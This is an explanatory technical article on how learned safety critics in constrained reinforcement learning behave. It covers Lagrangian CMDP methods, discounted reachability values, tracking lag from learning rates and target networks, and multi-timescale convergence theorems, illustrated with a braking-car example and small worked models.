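# Stability of learned safety critics in constrained reinforcement learning

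## What a safety critic estimates and how it is trained

A safety critic is a learned function that predicts how much harm, or how large a constraint violation, will follow from a state or action. In constrained reinforcement learning, the critic trains at the same time as the policy it evaluates. The policy shifts toward actions with low predicted danger, and each shift changes what the critic should predict. If the critic learns too slowly, its predictions apply to an earlier version of the policy. If it underestimates the danger in some region, it draws the policy into that region. Whether the two converge, and to what, depends on how fast each learns and on which quantity the critic estimates.

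### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to the next state s′. Its policy π is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, acts as a time horizon. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) writes it as γ = e^(−1/τ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon τ of about 100 steps and γ = 0.9 to about ten.

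The simplest way to add safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems, any penalty above some finite size makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever avoidance is possible. However, designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and one that is much too large can hinder exploration or cause numerical problems.

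A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and harm apart. The agent receives a cost c beside the reward, and the designer sets a limit d on expected cumulative cost. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected discounted cost. The task is then to maximise J_r(π) while keeping J_c(π) ≤ d. Most algorithms approach it through the Lagrangian, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give in its usual form:

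min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Suppose the limit is 10 and the current policy has an expected cost of 14. The bracket, expected cost minus the limit, equals 4, so a higher λ lowers the objective, and the minimisation pushes λ up. Each unit of cost then reduces the objective more, which favours policies that give up some reward to lower cost. If the expected cost falls to 8, the bracket turns negative and λ comes down again. It can fall no lower than zero, where only reward counts. Algorithms adjust π and λ in small, repeated steps. To do this they need a running estimate of J_c and of how each action changes it, which the safety critic supplies.

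### Cost value and safety value

A critic for a CMDP normally estimates the cost value: the expected discounted sum of costs from a state onward under a given policy. The cost value obeys a Bellman equation, which splits the future into the present step and everything after it:

V_c^π(s) = c(s) + γ E[V_c^π(s′)]

E denotes an average over the next states that the policy and the environment produce. A critic over actions, Q_c^π(s, a), has the same form, except that the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy.

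This equation lets a critic learn from single steps, without waiting for an episode to end. After one transition from s to s′ the algorithm forms a target, which is the observed cost plus γ times the critic's present estimate for s′. It then moves the estimate for s part of the way there:

estimate ← estimate + α (target − estimate)

The learning rate α sets the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the target that each update closes. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 2 and a target of 5, the new estimate is 2.3. This procedure is called temporal-difference learning, and using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

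What a safety critic estimates depends on its cost signal. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a signal of 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere and ends each episode at the first failure, so its critic estimates a discounted probability of failing. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) grades the signal by the size of the violation and gives less weight to violations that come after earlier ones. At one extreme of a sensitivity parameter, its function becomes a discounted probability of violation, the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps to the first violation. At the other extreme, it becomes an ordinary cost value, up to scale.

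Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that expected cost can hide a moment of danger by averaging it over a whole trajectory, whereas a car, for example, has to keep a safe distance at every moment. They also object to the cost limit because engineers choose it by intuition and have to choose it again for each task.

Their alternative starts from a constraint function h(s), which is zero or negative when the state satisfies the constraint and positive when it does not. The safety value of a state under a policy is the worst violation the policy will ever reach from there:

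V^π(s) = max over all t ≥ 0 of h(s_t), starting from s_0 = s

A higher value means more danger, and zero or below means safe. (Rao and colleagues write the same quantity with the opposite sign, so their equations have a minimum where these have a maximum.) The worst moment of a trajectory is either the present one or the worst of those still to come, which gives the self-consistency condition

V^π(s) = max{h(s), V^π(s′)}

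where s′ is the state that follows s under π. The condition has the shape of a Bellman equation with a maximum in place of the sum. It is exact for deterministic dynamics. In a random environment the usual learning rule averages over next states, and the result is then no longer a worst case over chance.

The states with V^π(s) ≤ 0 form the feasible set of the policy, the states from which it stays safe forever. Minimising over policies gives the optimal safety value, the lowest value that any policy can achieve from a state:

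V^opt(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V^opt(s′)}

The states where V^opt(s) ≤ 0 make up the largest feasible set, which control theorists call the viability kernel. Every policy's feasible set lies inside it.

### A braking car

The difference between V^π and V^opt is easy to compute for emergency braking. Hao and colleagues use this test case, as do Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A car travels at speed v toward a fixed obstacle at distance x. The constraint function is h = −x, which is positive once the car has passed the point of collision. A car that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) also uses this formula. The safety value of a constant-braking policy is therefore v²/(2b) − x.

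Let the car be 25 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with brakes that can manage at most 10 m/s².

| Braking under the policy | Stopping distance | Safety value at this state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | +15 |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 0 |
| 10 m/s² (the maximum) | 20 m | −5 |

The current state satisfies the constraint in every row, with h = −25. But it is outside the gentle policy's feasible set, just inside the middle policy's, and inside the full-braking policy's with 5 m to spare. The optimal safety value is −5, regardless of the car's current policy.

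If the car is at 15 m instead, even full braking gives +5, so no policy can prevent a failure, although none has happened yet. Massiani and colleagues point out that this is why it is not enough to require only that the next state be free of failure. The agent can follow that rule at every step and still reach a state where it has no acceptable action left.

### Why the safety value needs a discount

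Bootstrapping converges for the cost value because its Bellman update is a contraction. Applying the exact update to any two critics at every state shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore drive the critic's initial error to zero, and only one function satisfies the Bellman equation.

The undiscounted safety equation lacks this property. Suppose h never exceeds 50 and a newly initialised critic outputs 100 everywhere. Then max{h(s), 100} = 100 at every state, so the equation holds exactly and no amount of data will change the critic's output. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) analyse a version with only two values, safe and unsafe, in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*. They prove that labelling every state unsafe is a spurious solution. Each of the other solutions, possibly infinitely many,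 marks out a region in which the agent can stay safe forever and which it cannot enter from outside. Their algorithm still learns from the undiscounted equation, but it also trains on states that the designer already knows to be safe. They report that this helps to keep the critic from converging to the spurious solution.

Nearly everyone else adds a discount. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory that computes safe sets. For a given policy the discounted equation reads

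V^π(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V^π(s′)}

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) explain γ in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it stops now and only the present h(s) counts. The update is a contraction because the term (1 − γ)h(s) is the same for any two critics and taking a maximum with h(s) never widens the gap between them, so multiplying by γ shrinks it. Discounting also lets the stuck critic's value fall. At a state with h = −25, one full update with γ = 0.99 lowers it from 100 to 98.75.

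Discounting makes the critic less accurate. Even a perfectly learned critic often understates the true worst violation, though it never overstates it, because the right-hand side is a weighted average of h(s) and max{h(s), V^π(s′)} and so cannot exceed the larger of the two. For example, the car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 25 m away, with ten decisions a second, reaches the obstacle in about 1.6 seconds and has a true safety value of +15. The discounted equation gives about +10 with γ = 0.99 and about −11 with γ = 0.9. The negative value classifies the car as safe when it is sixteen steps from a certain collision. A failure-probability critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues also underestimates the risk, giving this collision a probability of 0.85 with γ = 0.99 and 0.19 with γ = 0.9.

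*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) shows that the discounted equation approaches the exact one as γ goes to 1. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the discounted solution as a good approximation but not an exact safety value. Hsu and colleagues guarantee that their discounted equation, which covers tasks where the system must also reach a target, errs on the side of caution, but they note that the safety-only equation has no such guarantee. Castellano and colleagues observe that users compensate in practice with conservative thresholds, treating a state as safe only if its value is below zero by some margin.

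Raising γ toward 1 slows the critic's convergence. At γ = 0.9, about seven full sweeps of updates halve an initial error; at γ = 0.99, the same reduction can take about 69. The higher γ gives the critic a more faithful target, but the critic takes longer to reach it, which matters a good deal when the policy is changing while the critic learns.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sign error by multiplying the constraint function at each future moment by a shrinking positive factor, which cannot change its sign, before taking the extreme over time. For staying safe, the discrete-time form is V^π(s) = max{h(s), γV^π(s′)}, a contraction whose solution is positive exactly when a violation lies ahead. Over an infinite horizon, however, the discounted margins of a safe trajectory shrink to zero,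 so every safe state receives the value zero and the critic no longer distinguishes a car with 5 m to spare from one with 50 m.

### Training the critic beside the policy

Actor-critic algorithms train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic, which estimates a value used to update the actor. Constrained versions have one critic for reward and another for safety. In Yu and colleagues' training loop, the agent acts, and the algorithm moves both critics toward their targets and updates the actor to reduce −Q + λQ_h, where Q is the reward value of the actor's chosen action and Q_h is its safety value. The algorithm then raises or lowers the multiplier λ. The actor, critics and multiplier can each have a separate learning rate.

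Bootstrapping trains a critic on targets computed partly from its own estimates, so neural-network critics usually need some safeguard to keep learning stable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) follows the common practice of treating the target as a constant during each update. Many algorithms also keep a target network, a delayed or slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the estimate for s′. The copy makes learning more stable, but the critic then learns from somewhat outdated estimates.

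On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. Off-policy algorithms also reuse data from earlier policies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) contrasts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which empties its store of experience after each policy update, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which samples randomly from a replay buffer, a large store of past transitions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the buffer as a sliding window in which new interactions replace the oldest ones.

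Training a safety critic from a replay buffer can make it unclear which policy the critic is evaluating. Srinivasan and colleagues encountered this problem because the target in their critic's loss includes the next action recorded in the data. When the buffer is full of early, reckless behaviour, the critic overestimates the danger of a cautious action that was followed by a risky one. They therefore trained the critic on a separate buffer of fresh rollouts from a policy restricted to actions the critic rates as low-risk. Yu and colleagues instead compute the target using the action the current policy would take in s′. The critic then evaluates the current policy, but old policies still determine which states appear in the data often enough for its estimates to be accurate.

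A safety critic's training target can stay fixed while the policy changes. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* rates options, which are prepared courses of action that run for several steps, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. The correct rating of an option does not depend on that higher-level policy, so the critic can be trained in advance on data from any policy. In most of the field's algorithms, the critic estimates V^π or V_c^π, so its target changes with every update to π.

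### The value of the current policy and the optimal value

A critic's distance from the optimal safety value has two sources, which simple addition separates:

critic − V^opt = (critic − V^π) + (V^π − V^opt)

The difference critic − V^π is estimation error. It includes tracking lag, which arises because the policy has changed since the critic last caught up, and which a faster critic can reduce. The difference V^π − V^opt is due to the policy and is never negative. Even a critic that evaluates the current policy without error differs from the optimal safety value by this amount, unless the policy becomes safe enough to achieve that value.

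For the gently braking car, a perfect critic outputs +15 at a state whose optimal value is −5. If the car brakes at the full 10 m/s² for a tenth of a second and then returns to its policy, the value improves to +13.05, so the critic does steer the actor toward harder braking. But every available action still has a value above zero. A safety filter, which overrides a task policy's action when the critic rates it unsafe, would reject every action if it required a value of zero or below, even though the car can stop from that state with 5 m to spare.

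The policy has to brake at 8 m/s² or more for the critic to have the right sign at this state, and at 10 m/s² for the critic to match V^opt exactly. A good driving policy may have no reason to brake at 10 m/s², since achieving the best safe return, the highest reward attainable by a policy that stays safe, may require braking only as hard as necessary. Yu and colleagues argue against learning V^opt alone because its policy always minimizes the violation, while the safest action is needed only at the edge of the feasible set.

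In experiments, the policy's share of the gap shrinks during training. Yang and colleagues plot the feasible region of a braking policy after 50 and 10,000 training steps. After 50 steps, the policy enters states from which it goes on to violate the constraint, while after 10,000 steps its whole trajectory stays inside the permitted region. They expect the same pattern in safe reinforcement learning generally, because a randomly initialized policy starts with a small feasible region that grows toward the maximum.

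However, growth is not automatic. Hao and colleagues computed the true boundary of the largest feasible set by simulating full braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds, then compared several algorithms from the same 15 starting states. After 1,600 updates, their own method stopped in time from all 15, and its critic's learned boundary followed the true one over most of the state space, with larger errors where the agent had rarely been. After the same number of updates, PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a learned multiplier, failed to stop in time from at least one starting state. Because stopping in time was possible from all 15, a perfect critic of that PPO-Lagrangian policy would have rated at least one state in the largest feasible set as unsafe.

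## How learning rates determine the critic's error: a worked example

Tracking lag is easy to calculate by hand in two small models, which are illustrations and do not come from published studies. The first has a single state and a cost that rises while the critic learns. The second adds a policy and a Lagrange multiplier, so the critic's errors affect the cost it estimates.

### A critic following a rising cost

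Suppose the environment has one state, in which the agent pays a cost c at every step. The true cost value is V = c/(1 − γ), so c = 0.10 and γ = 0.99 give V = 10. The critic stores a single estimate, y, and updates it by temporal-difference learning with learning rate β:

y ← y + β(c + γy − y)

Because c = (1 − γ)V, the bracket equals (1 − γ)(V − y), and the update becomes

y ← y + κ(V − y), with κ = β(1 − γ)

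Each update therefore closes a fraction κ of the critic's error, rather than β, because bootstrapping includes the critic's own estimate in the target. When y is too low by 1, the target is too low by 0.99, so the update can correct only the 0.01 gap between them. With β = 0.1, the critic takes about 693 updates to halve its error, compared with about seven if it could train directly on the true value.

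Now let the policy change so that V rises by δ with every update. The lag V − y shrinks by the factor 1 − κ and then grows by δ. Starting from zero, after n updates it is

lag = (δ/κ)(1 − (1 − κ)^n)

The critic's error approaches a ceiling of δ/κ, where δ is the change in the true value per update and κ is the fraction of the error that each update removes. At this ceiling, each update removes as much error as the drift adds. If the cost per step rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.20 over 10,000 updates, the true value rises from 10 to 20, so δ = 0.001.

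| Learning rate β | Effective rate κ | Ceiling on the lag | Lag after 10,000 updates | Critic's estimate (true value 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Suppose the cost limit is 15. The policy exceeds it from update 5,000 onward, and the fastest critic's estimate passes 15 at about update 6,000. The two slower critics still rate the policy as safe at the end, when its true cost is a third above the limit. If the cost then stays at 0.20, the critic with β = 0.01 needs about 2,300 more updates to reach 15, and the one with β = 0.001 needs about 64,000.

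The same formula applies when the policy becomes safer, but the critic overestimates the cost, which reduces reward rather than safety. Lag is dangerous when pursuing reward raises cost, or when the critic starts too low. If the critic starts at zero and the true value is a constant 20, it takes about 1,400 updates to reach 15 with β = 0.1, and about 139,000 with β = 0.001. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes this kind of early underestimation in navigation tasks with sparse obstacles, where the policies violated the constraint in both training and testing. The paper attributes the bias to the sparsity of the cost signal and considers it the major bottleneck in such tasks, ahead of the exploration method.

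A longer horizon increases the lag both by slowing the critic and by magnifying the change in V that a given change in c produces. If c rises by Δc per update, the ceiling is Δc/(β(1 − γ)²). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the true value by ten and the ceiling by a hundred.

### Why the fastest rate is not the best

The example so far has no noise. Suppose instead that each step incurs a cost of 1 at random, with a probability that is 0.2 by the end of the run. The critic's estimate then fluctuates with a variance of roughly 8β, while the squared lag settles near 0.01/β². At β = 1, the lag is only 0.1, but the typical fluctuation is 2.8. At β = 0.1, the lag is 1.0 and the typical fluctuation is 0.9. The sum of the variance and the squared lag is lowest near β = 0.14.

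*Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2021) finds the same trade-off in a much more general setting with finitely many states and actions. Its bound on the critic's average squared error has three terms. The first comes from the initial error and fades as the run gets longer. The second comes from noise and grows with β. The third comes from the policy's drift and is proportional to α²/β², where α is the policy's step size. The drift term also contains 1/(1 − γ) to the ninth power, compared with the fourth power in the one-state model's squared lag. Because the bound is an upper limit, actual errors may grow more slowly with the horizon.

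### Adding a policy and a multiplier

In the one-state model, the cost rises regardless of the critic's output. In a constrained algorithm, the critic's output can change the multiplier, which changes the policy and therefore the true cost. Zeng and colleagues use the critic's output to update the multiplier, as do Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

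A minimal model of this loop has three variables:

- x is the policy's true cost minus the limit.
- l is the multiplier minus the value at which the best policy just meets the limit.
- y is the critic's estimate of x.

Assume that return falls off quadratically, with curvature m, as cost moves away from the level that would earn the most reward. For small steps, gradient ascent on the Lagrangian then gives

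x′ = −αmx − αl

l′ = ηy

y′ = κ(x − y)

where a prime now means the change per update, η is the multiplier's learning rate and κ is the critic's effective rate. Only the multiplier uses the critic. The policy follows its true gradient.

To find out whether a disturbance dies away, try solutions in which all three variables change as e^(st). The equations become (s + αm)x = −αl, sl = ηy and (s + κ)y = κx. Eliminating l and y leaves s(s + αm)(s + κ) + αηκ = 0, which expands to the characteristic polynomial

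s³ + (κ + αm)s² + καm·s + αηκ = 0

The disturbance dies away if every root has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the Routh–Hurwitz test says this happens exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here that means (κ + αm)καm > αηκ, or, after division by ακ,

η < m(κ + αm)

The table uses m = 1 and α = 0.01. Its last column shows what happens when η = 0.015.

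| Effective critic rate κ | Limit on η | Oscillation at η = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | shrinks by about 90% per cycle of 550 updates |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | shrinks by about a third per cycle of 710 updates |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | grows by about 29% per cycle of 1,700 updates |

In the unstable case, the true cost rises above the limit while the critic's estimate is still below it, so the multiplier keeps falling and the cost keeps rising. The multiplier starts to rise once the estimate passes the limit. It keeps rising after the true cost has fallen back below the limit, because the estimate lags and is still above it. The policy becomes far too cautious, and the next swing is larger. With a perfect critic (y = x), this model is stable at every η, although for η above 0.0025 the cost still overshoots a few times before it settles.

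With γ = 0.99 and one critic update per policy update, κ is at most 0.01 for any β up to 1, and β = 0.1 gives the table's bottom row. Critics with long horizons are therefore close to the case where κ is negligible and the limit on η is about αm². Even then, the loop is stable if the multiplier updates slowly enough, but the critic can be wrong for a long time before the loop settles.

The usual remedy is timescale separation, which gives the learners such different step sizes that the slow ones barely move while the fast ones converge. The critic normally learns fastest and the multiplier slowest, and the formal convergence results in Panda and Bhatnagar's finite-time analysis of three-timescale constrained actor-critic methods (2023) rely on this ordering. Another option is to keep the critic out of the multiplier's update. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires,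 2026) adjusts the multiplier using the measured costs of episodes, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) does so using a cost estimate from recently completed episodes. The critic's lag then cannot affect the multiplier directly, but an average over past episodes also lags.

### Target networks and update schedules

The learning rate in a configuration file is only one of the settings that determine κ. A target network, the slowly changing copy of the critic, adds a second delay. Let the copy move a fraction ρ of the way toward the critic at each update. The one-state critic's effective rate then becomes approximately

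κ ≈ (1 − γ)βρ/(β + ρ)

The smaller of β and ρ mostly determines κ. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use ρ = 0.005 for their critics, which lowers κ from 0.001 to about 0.00005 when β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The critic in the rising-cost example then ends at 12.1 instead of 19.0, so it misses a violation that it would have detected without the target network. Raising β to 1 barely helps, because ρ still limits κ.

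Multi-step targets speed the critic up. If the target adds n observed costs before it uses the critic's estimate, then κ = β(1 − γ^n). Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose γ = 0.999 and n = 10 for their navigation tasks, and γ = 0.99 and n = 1 for most of their velocity tasks. The factor 1 − γ^n is about 0.01 in both cases, so in the one-state model the ten-step target cancels the slowdown from the longer horizon. The drawback is that an older policy may have chosen the actions that produced those ten costs if the data come from a replay buffer.

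Running several critic updates per policy update speeds up the critic relative to the policy. After k updates the critic has removed a fraction 1 − (1 − κ)^k of its error, which is close to kκ when κ is small. With β = 0.01 and ten critic updates per policy update, the critic in the example ends at 19.0 instead of 13.7. The extra updates require more computation, and more data if each one needs fresh experience. Zeng and colleagues measured this in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without crossing three unsafe bridges. They compared their single-sample algorithm with a version that trained the critic on five separate trajectories before every policy update. The second version converged in fewer iterations but used its data less efficiently.

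Delaying the policy changes the same ratio by letting the critic learn for several steps between policy updates. In the three-variable model, this can cause instability. Suppose the policy updates only every second step while the multiplier updates at every step. This halves α and leaves η unchanged. With κ = 0.001, the limit on η falls from 0.011 to 0.006, so a multiplier with η = 0.008 becomes unstable. To avoid this, the delay has to apply to the multiplier as well.

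Replay adds a delay that no learning rate can remove. If the one-state critic samples evenly from costs recorded over the last 2,000 updates, its average sample is 1,000 updates old, which adds 1.0 to the lag at any β. Simsir and colleagues acknowledge that their replay-trained safety critic estimates the risk of a mixture of past behaviour rather than of the current policy. They accept the error because the buffer preserves examples of costly events, which can become rare as the policy improves.

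### What the models leave out

Both models treat the critic as a single adjustable number. A neural network shares its weights across states, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the critic may be accurate where data are plentiful but badly wrong in the states the policy will visit next. The network's learning rate scales the change in its weights rather than setting the fraction of the error to correct, so a value such as 0.0003 cannot replace β in the formulas. Equal learning rates for the actor and the critic also do not mean that their outputs change equally fast.

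A larger omission is that the policy in these models never follows the critic's gradient. In many deep algorithms it does, and the policy can then shift toward actions whose cost the critic underestimates. This may cause errors that lag alone cannot produce. The one-state critic's estimate is a weighted average of its starting value and past true values, so it stays between 10 and 20 in the rising-cost example, whereas a neural critic's output can fall outside such a range.

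### Experiments that vary the rates

Few published experiments isolate the effect of a safety critic's learning rate. Srinivasan and colleagues tested an extreme case by switching off the critic's online training while the policy pretrained on Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot. Training the critic alongside the policy was safer, even during pretraining.

Other results show that the critic does not need the highest nominal rate. Moghimi and Ávila Pires searched critic rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003, together with several discount factors. They do not report results for each rate, but they chose 0.00003 for navigation and 0.0001 for velocity tasks, both below the policy's 0.0003. With these settings, their method outperformed every baseline on all sixteen navigation tasks. In a comparable search for the baselines, the default settings generally worked best. Their multiplier does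 not depend on the critic, which removes one way a slow critic can cause trouble.

*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) studies methods in which the policy learns faster than the critic, reversing the usual order. Its constrained algorithm with modified learning rates gave the best results in two of three Safety-Gym environments. This result compares whole algorithms, so it does not isolate the effect of the critic's learning rate.

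Ganai and colleagues provide the most direct test of a safety function's learning rate. Besides a cost critic, their algorithm learns p(s), an estimate of the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint from state s. The policy's objective weights reward by 1 − p(s), so the agent mainly tries to reduce cost where p is high. The algorithm updates p more slowly than the critics and the policy, but faster than the multiplier, so that p approaches the violation probability of the safest policy rather than the current one.

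When Ganai and colleagues made p learn faster or slower than this, the agent became too conservative and reward fell. They explain that a fast p converges to the violation probability of the current policy, which may be much higher than necessary, and that the multiplier can become very large before a slow p converges. Rao and colleagues want the safety value of the current policy, so they make their safety critic the fast learner.

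## Convergence theorems for constrained actor-critic methods

Most convergence theorems for constrained actor-critic methods rely on the timescale separation described above, with the critic fastest and the multiplier slowest. These theorems belong to multi-timescale stochastic approximation, the theory of coupled quantities that an algorithm updates in small, noisy steps of different sizes. They show that the critic's tracking lag disappears in the long run if the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. They differ in how fast this happens, how good a policy the algorithm reaches, and whether the guarantee covers the final policy or only an average over training.

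### Step sizes and the idea of the proof

Let β_n, α_n and η_n be the step sizes of the critic, the policy and the multiplier at update n. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use the standard conditions, which for three learners are:

- The sums of β_n, of α_n and of η_n are all infinite.
- The sums of β_n², of α_n² and of η_n² are all finite.
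- The ratios α_n/β_n and η_n/α_n tend to zero.

The first condition lets each learner's parameters move any distance, so a bad starting point cannot leave them permanently out of reach of a solution. The second limits noise. Each update adds noise with variance proportional to the square of its step size, so if the squares have a finite sum, the total variance of the remaining noise shrinks toward zero. The third condition makes the learners update on different timescales.

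Step sizes of n^(−0.6) for the critic, n^(−0.8) for the policy and n^(−1) for the multiplier satisfy all three conditions. After 100 updates, the critic's step is only 2.5 times the policy's. After a million, it is about 16 times the policy's and 250 times the multiplier's. Because the separation grows this slowly, the critic can spend a long early period not much faster than the policy, even when a theorem guarantees convergence in the limit.

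The proof freezes the slow variables. Take a fast variable x, such as the critic, and a slow variable y, such as the policy:

x ← x + β_n (f(x, y) + noise)

y ← y + α_n (g(x, y) + noise)

Chow and colleagues rewrite the slow update of y as β_n times (α_n/β_n)(g(x, y) + noise). If time advances by β_n at each update, y moves at a speed proportional to α_n/β_n, which tends to zero. Over any fixed time interval, y is therefore eventually almost constant, and the critic x follows the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, y) with y held fixed. If this equation converges to a single point x*(y) for every fixed y, the critic ends up close to x*(y). They then substitute x*(y) for x in the slow equation and analyze y alone using dy/dt = g(x*(y), y).

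With three learners, the argument runs through the same steps twice:

1. Hold the policy and the multiplier fixed, and show that the critic converges to the value of that policy.
2. Replace the critic by this value, hold the multiplier fixed, and show that the policy converges to a local optimum of the Lagrangian.
3. Replace both by their limits, and show that the multiplier converges.

In the three-variable model of the previous section, the first substitution sets y = x. This gives the perfect critic that made the model stable at every η. The substitution requires x*(y) to be unique and to change smoothly, so that a small policy change cannot make the critic's target jump. If several targets are possible, the proof requires set-valued analysis, which comes up again with JointSAC.

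Chow and colleagues finish the proof by using the Lagrangian as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction along the limiting dynamics and so rules out endless cycling. They conclude that the limit is a local saddle point. Because they minimise cost rather than maximise reward, this means that no small change to the policy lowers the Lagrangian and no change to the multiplier raises it. The policy there is a locally optimal solution of the constrained problem.

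### From lookup tables to risk constraints

Borkar (2005) introduced the first constrained actor-critic algorithm, which minimised long-run average cost and stored its values in a lookup table with one entry per state. Bhatnagar (2010) extended the approach to discounted costs and function approximation, in which a limited set of adjustable weights represents the values of many states. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012) applied function approximation to the average-cost setting, with a temporal-difference critic and a policy-gradient actor. According to Panda and Bhatnagar's three-timescale analysis (2023), which recounts this history, all three works prove asymptotic convergence but do not establish how many samples the algorithms need.

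Chow and colleagues constrained risk instead of expected cost. One of their constraints limits the conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of episodes. This quantity depends on the whole distribution of an episode's cost, so the algorithm adds a second component to the state that tracks the remaining cost budget. It also learns the threshold at which the worst outcomes begin. The algorithm uses four step sizes, the largest for the critic, followed by those for the threshold, the policy and the multiplier. The policies converge with probability one to a locally optimal policy.

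One of that result's two demanding conditions is that the critic's Bellman residual, the largest mismatch between the two sides of its Bellman equation, tends to zero. The critic's error can be as large as the residual divided by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 a residual of 0.1 allows an error of 10. Chow and colleagues prove that their linear critic converges to the best fit its features allow, but that fit has zero residual only if the features can represent the value of every policy reached during training. The theorem therefore largely assumes that the critic becomes accurate, which a user of a safety critic would want it to prove.

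The other condition is that states are sampled with discounted frequencies, so that early states count more than late ones. An agent that simply follows its policy does not produce such data. Chow and colleagues suggest this may be why they found no rigorous convergence analysis of discounted actor-critic methods of this kind under the data that the policy generates.

Chow and colleagues use a single critic to estimate the sum of the task cost and the penalty that λ puts on exceeding the budget, so they have no separate safety critic. An earlier version of their algorithm learned a second value function for the constraint, but they abandoned it because it added approximation error and slowed convergence.

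### How quickly the critic catches up

The 2023 three-timescale analysis gives convergence rates for this scheme in average-cost problems. At each update, the algorithm samples one transition from the current policy and uses it for every learner. The critic is again linear and estimates the combined cost. The algorithm updates the multiplier using a separate running average of observed constraint costs, which changes at the critic's rate, so critic errors affect the multiplier only through the policy.

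Let the critic's step shrink as n^(−p), the policy's as n^(−q) and the multiplier's as n^(−w), with p < q < w ≤ 1. After t updates, the bound on the critic's average squared error has three terms, apart from constants:

t^(−(1−p)) + t^(−p) log t + t^(−2(q−p))

As in Zeng and colleagues' bound, the terms come from the critic's initial error, noise and tracking lag, in that order. A smaller p makes the critic's steps larger, which reduces lag but increases noise.

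The constant in the lag term depends on how far the critic's target moves when the policy changes. The paper's estimate of this sensitivity grows with the inverse square of the slowest rate at which the averaged critic update corrects an error, so a critic that corrects errors slowly may also have a target that moves further. This correction rate plays a role similar to 1 − γ in discounted problems.

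The policy's guarantee bounds the squared gradient of the Lagrangian, which is zero when no small policy change improves the objective. The bound includes the critic's error and a term t^(−(w−q)) for the movement of the multiplier. Setting p = 0.4, q = 0.6 and w = 1 balances the terms, and the bound then falls as t^(−0.4), up to logarithms. Reaching a squared gradient of ε therefore takes about ε^(−2.5) samples, so a target ten times smaller requires about 316 times as many. Wu and colleagues had found the same exponent for unconstrained two-timescale methods. If the critic's features cannot represent the true value, they add an error that more data does not remove.

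The schedule that gives the best rate has p = 0.4, which does not satisfy the conditions of the older almost-sure proof because the critic's squared steps, n^(−0.8), have an infinite sum. Setting p just above 0.5 satisfies those conditions. The best q is then near 2/3, and the same bounds give a rate of about t^(−1/3), or ε^(−3) samples.

The guarantee is also limited in a safety setting. It applies to the best iterate, the policy with the smallest gradient at any point in the run, but does not identify that policy. It bounds only the gradient with respect to the policy, at the multiplier's current value. If λ is still too low, a policy can be nearly optimal for that λ and break the cost limit.

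On three Safety-Gym tasks, the paper's algorithms and a constrained deep Q-network all met the average-cost limit. The natural-gradient version, which rescales each policy update according to how much it changes the action probabilities, had or tied for the highest average reward on every task. But on the point-robot navigation task, its lead of 0.00018 over the Q-network was smaller than either standard error (0.0006 and 0.0007).

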